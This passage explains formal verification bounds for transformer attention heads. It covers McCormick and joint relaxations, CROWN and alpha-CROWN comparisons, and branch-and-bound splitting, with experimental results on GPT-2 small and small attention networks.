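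The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. Its second-order part is $|P\delta|^2/d$, where $P$ subtracts the mean from every coordinate. This is a sum of $d$ squares, and its maximum over the ball is $\rho^2/d$. Any single coordinate of $P\delta$ can reach $\rho\sqrt{1-1/d}$, so bounding the coordinates separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. The ratio is $d-1$, which is 767 in GPT-2 small. One quadratic constraint on the whole vector avoids the loss, as the identity

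$$\frac{\rho^2}{d} - \frac{|P\delta|^2}{d} = \frac1d\big(\rho^2 - |\delta|^2\big) + \frac1d\big(|\delta|^2 - |P\delta|^2\big)$$

proves. The multiplier is $1/d$, and the last term is never negative because subtracting the mean cannot lengthen a vector.

The factor of 767 also depends on the shape of the set. If each coordinate of $\delta$ moves in its own interval $[-h,h]$, half of them can rise by $h$ while the other half fall by $h$, and the true maximum is $h^2$. The coordinatewise bound is just under $4h^2$, less than four times as large. The gap over a box can be larger for other functions. For every $n \ge 18$, Boland and colleagues construct a sum of products of $n$ variables in a box for which the McCormick range is at least $\sqrt n/3$ times as wide as necessary, which is a factor of about 9 for 768 variables.

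Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds cannot remove the loss. Tilting a line raises it at one end of the interval and lowers it at the other, but the two ends still determine how high it must be at the center. The McCormick planes for a product behave the same way, with the product of the two half-widths in place of $\tfrac12\omega_o^2$. Tuning can help in a deeper network, because the slopes chosen in later layers change how earlier errors are weighted in the result. This is consistent with the larger gains Liu and colleagues found for six-layer classifiers. Ataei shows that the advantage disappears from the leading term as the perturbation shrinks, provided the slopes approach the true derivatives.

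ReLU networks have a similar limit, which Salman and colleagues named the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. No fast verifier that relaxes each activation function separately can be tighter than a linear program built from the convex hulls of the individual ReLUs. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) avoided this limit by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The resulting convex hull can require exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast verifier certified more images than the best possible method under the old limit. The joint relaxation of an attention head also treats a larger piece of the network as one unit, but it requires much more computation.

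Ataei checked the prediction on blocks of GPT-2 small, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In each of 132 test cases, one token at the input of a block could move, and the bound applied to the nonlinear part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. The predicted looseness had a median of 140 and ranged from 33 to 722. The effective rank accounted for a median factor of 11. A further factor of about 14 came from using separate bounds, which ignore cancellation between terms of opposite sign and assume that the two factors of a product are aligned.

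The verifier CROWN, which propagates linear bounds backward through a network, gave bounds about as loose as predicted. At the two smaller radii, its bounds were between $1.26$ and $2.34$ times the predicted sum of separate maxima, and ranking the cases by predicted looseness gave almost the same order as ranking them by actual looseness (rank correlation $0.98$). Between 79% and 92% of the predicted sum came from the activation function in the feed-forward layer and the products of attention weights and values.

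### GPT-2 small with every token perturbed

The earlier exact comparison on GPT-2 small kept the query fixed. Ataei also let the query move, keeping each token within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the token's length. No exact worst case is available in this setting, so the table gives median gaps from the best attack found, as percentages of the range over which the output moves. The second column gives the median ratio between the upper and lower limits of a head's least certain attention weight.

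| Radius | Upper limit / lower limit of a weight | Joint relaxation: gap | Separate bound: gap | Joint gap within 1% | Joint gap within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.9% | 20.5% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 3.4 | 4.8% | 23.3% | 16% | 88% |
| 1% | 14 | 13.5% | 32.2% | 7% | 37% |
| 2% | 190 | 21.2% | 34.9% | 7% | 24% |

The first three rows include only query positions with 5 keys, while the last two also include positions with 9 and 13, which explains part of the jump between 0.5% and 1%. With 5 keys throughout, the joint gap at 1% is 9.8%, so it still doubles when the radius doubles. For an individual head at the three smallest radii, the joint relaxation's absolute gap grew with a median exponent of $2.04$, while the output range grew with an exponent of $1.00$. Between 1% and 2%, the gap's exponent fell to $1.83$.

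The bounds are less accurate when the query can vary than when it is fixed. The logarithm of the weight ratio is about $2.4$ times as large, and the relative gap is about five times as large.

On these heads, the logarithm of the weight ratio is roughly 250 times the relative radius, so changing a token by 0.4% already allows a weight to change by a factor of about 2.7. On Ataei's synthetic heads, every method was loose when this factor was between $e$ and $e^8$, and 94% of the GPT-2 cases fell in that range at a radius of 1%. The inapproximability result shows that efficient methods cannot avoid such looseness on some heads when the perturbation set is a box, but it does not cover the balls used here.

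Certificates can become accurate again if one key dominates throughout the set. Ataei saw this on synthetic heads with very large score matrices, where the separate bound was essentially exact in half of the random draws. But larger weights increase both the differences between scores and their swings, whereas a larger set increases only the swings. In GPT-2, only two of the 6,480 cases had a key that provably dominated.

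### Comparison with linear bound propagation

Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes by gradient descent, on the same heads and perturbations. Both treat the softmax as one operation and use the convex bounds of Wei, Wu and colleagues for it. Every case in the next table has 5 keys, and the gaps are again medians.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Joint relaxation | CROWN gap / joint gap | α-CROWN gap / joint gap |
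|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% | 22.2 | 17.5 |

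The joint relaxation was tighter in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. With a fixed query, its advantage is nearly constant, because CROWN's gap also grows roughly with the square of the radius (measured exponent $2.11$). With a varying query, CROWN's exponent is $2.39$, and the advantage rises from a factor of about 8 to 22. At a radius of 1%, CROWN overestimates the worst case by more than twice the range over which the output can move.

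Tuning α-CROWN further did not help. On 1,152 of the cases, Ataei varied the number of iterations from 20 to 500 and tried two learning rates, and the median ratio to the joint relaxation changed by less than 0.1%. This agrees with the argument about slopes, but that argument covers only the second-order part of a computation, and a head's output also has a linear part. Ataei therefore offers the argument as an interpretation of the single-head results, not as a proof.

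CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN takes 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, compared with 10 seconds or more for the joint relaxation. The best quick bound depends on the radius. With a varying query, CROWN is tighter than the separate bound at a radius of 0.2% (18.6% against 21.3%) but much looser at 0.5% (63.6% against 23.3%). Both are valid upper bounds, so a verifier can compute both and keep the lower one. Plain interval arithmetic was useless at every radius, with gaps of 6 to 19 times the output's range.

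### Splitting the set

Halving both intervals splits the box into four smaller ones and divides the gap of a product by four on each. The proof has to succeed on all four boxes. If the original intervals double in length, a verifier therefore needs four times as many boxes to keep the same accuracy.

A square needs fewer pieces than a product because it has only one variable to split. *Compact mixed-integer programming relaxations in quadratic optimization* (2020) gives the area between the McCormick bounds for $y = x^2$ on an interval of length $\ell$ as $\ell^3/4$. It also proves that $n$ pieces of equal length achieve the smallest possible total area, $\ell^3/(4n^2)$. Doubling the number of pieces thus divides the error by four, while a product needs four times as many pieces for the same reduction.

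The quadratic law also covers more complicated functions. According to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017), the error of McCormick relaxations at any point is at most a constant times the square of the box's width. Uniform splitting is impractical because it produces too many boxes. A query-key score with 64 coordinates involves 128 intervals, so halving each one would produce $2^{128}$ boxes, about $3\times10^{38}$.

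Branch-and-bound splits only the parts on which the proof fails. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the method as stopping when no such parts are left or when one of them yields a counterexample. Splitting an intermediate signal also restricts which inputs matter. In a branch where the signal is positive, only inputs that make it positive matter. Linear bound propagation does not use this restriction by default, so β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a nonnegative multiplier, as in the S-procedure, and tunes the multiplier together with the slopes.

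### Choosing where to split

GenBaB, the extension of α,β-CROWN to general nonlinearities, chooses both a signal and a point at which to cut its interval. For each candidate, Shi, Jin and colleagues estimate the new certified bound by substituting stored linear bounds that relate the signal directly to the input. They choose the cutting points in advance by minimizing the total area or volume between the upper and lower bounds on both sides of the cut, and store them in a lookup table. For a single product bounded by one plane above and one below, the best point is always the midpoint, because the total volume is proportional to the sum of the squares of the two new intervals' half-widths. Other points can be better for an activation function, or for a signal that feeds several operations.

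The choice of which neurons to split, and where, strongly affects how many images can be verified. On a network with four layers of 100 GELU neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 44 of 100 images without branching. Splitting at midpoints, with a selection rule adapted from ReLU networks, raised this to 64. The new selection rule raised it to 74, and adding precomputed cutting points raised it to 82. On a network of the same size with sine activations, the corresponding counts were 4, 9, 56 and 60.

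Branching can also stop helping when the input set is large, as the GELU network's results show. The 82 images are for perturbations of up to 1/255 of the pixel range. At 2/255, branching raised the number of verified images from 39 to 65, but at 8/255 it raised the number only from 34 to 35. Without branching, more images were verified at 2/255 than at 1/255 for some networks, so the models or the images probably differ between radii, and only counts at the same radius are comparable. The time limit was 300 seconds per image in the main experiments.

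Shi, Jin and colleagues also tested three small networks with a single self-attention layer, which Wei and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the number of verified images out of 500.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, no branching | With branching | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

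Branching settled most of the open cases for the medium network. In the large network, 250 images still had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

An attention head's scores are a natural choice for splitting because there is only one per key. Ataei cuts the interval of one score at its midpoint and solves the joint relaxation separately for the inputs that put that score below the midpoint and those that put it above. Narrowing the score interval narrows the weight intervals and brings the secants closer to the exponential. The largest bound among the remaining parts is a valid certificate. A part needs no further work if its bound is no higher than the output of a known input, or if the solver proves that it contains no inputs.

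For one prompt, 5 keys and a radius of 1%, 24 solves per head cut the median gap across all 144 heads from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. The attack found no better inputs during the search, so the improvement came entirely from tighter certificates. On the 24 hardest heads at a radius of 0.2%, the gap fell from 3.7% to 0.49%. Halving all five score intervals would have required 32 parts. At 22 seconds per solve, 24 solves take about nine minutes per head, or 21 hours for the whole model at one position in one prompt.

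Those runs always split the score with the most slack between secant and exponential, even when the key's value was too low for that slack to matter. Ataei's alternative rule computes the theoretical error bound for both halves of every possible split and picks the split whose larger bound is smallest. On 72 of the heads, it reached a median gap of 1.3% with the same number of solves, compared with 2.9% for the simpler rule.

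Enough splits of this kind bring the gap as close to zero as desired when the query is fixed, but when it varies, the error bound stays above a positive limit. This limit comes from the covariance between the query and key perturbations. That part of the bound depends on the radii of the token sets, so narrowing the score intervals does not reduce it. Reducing it would require splitting the token sets, and covering a 64-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{64}$ of them. Fewer pieces could be enough if only a few directions of the query and key had a large effect on their product.
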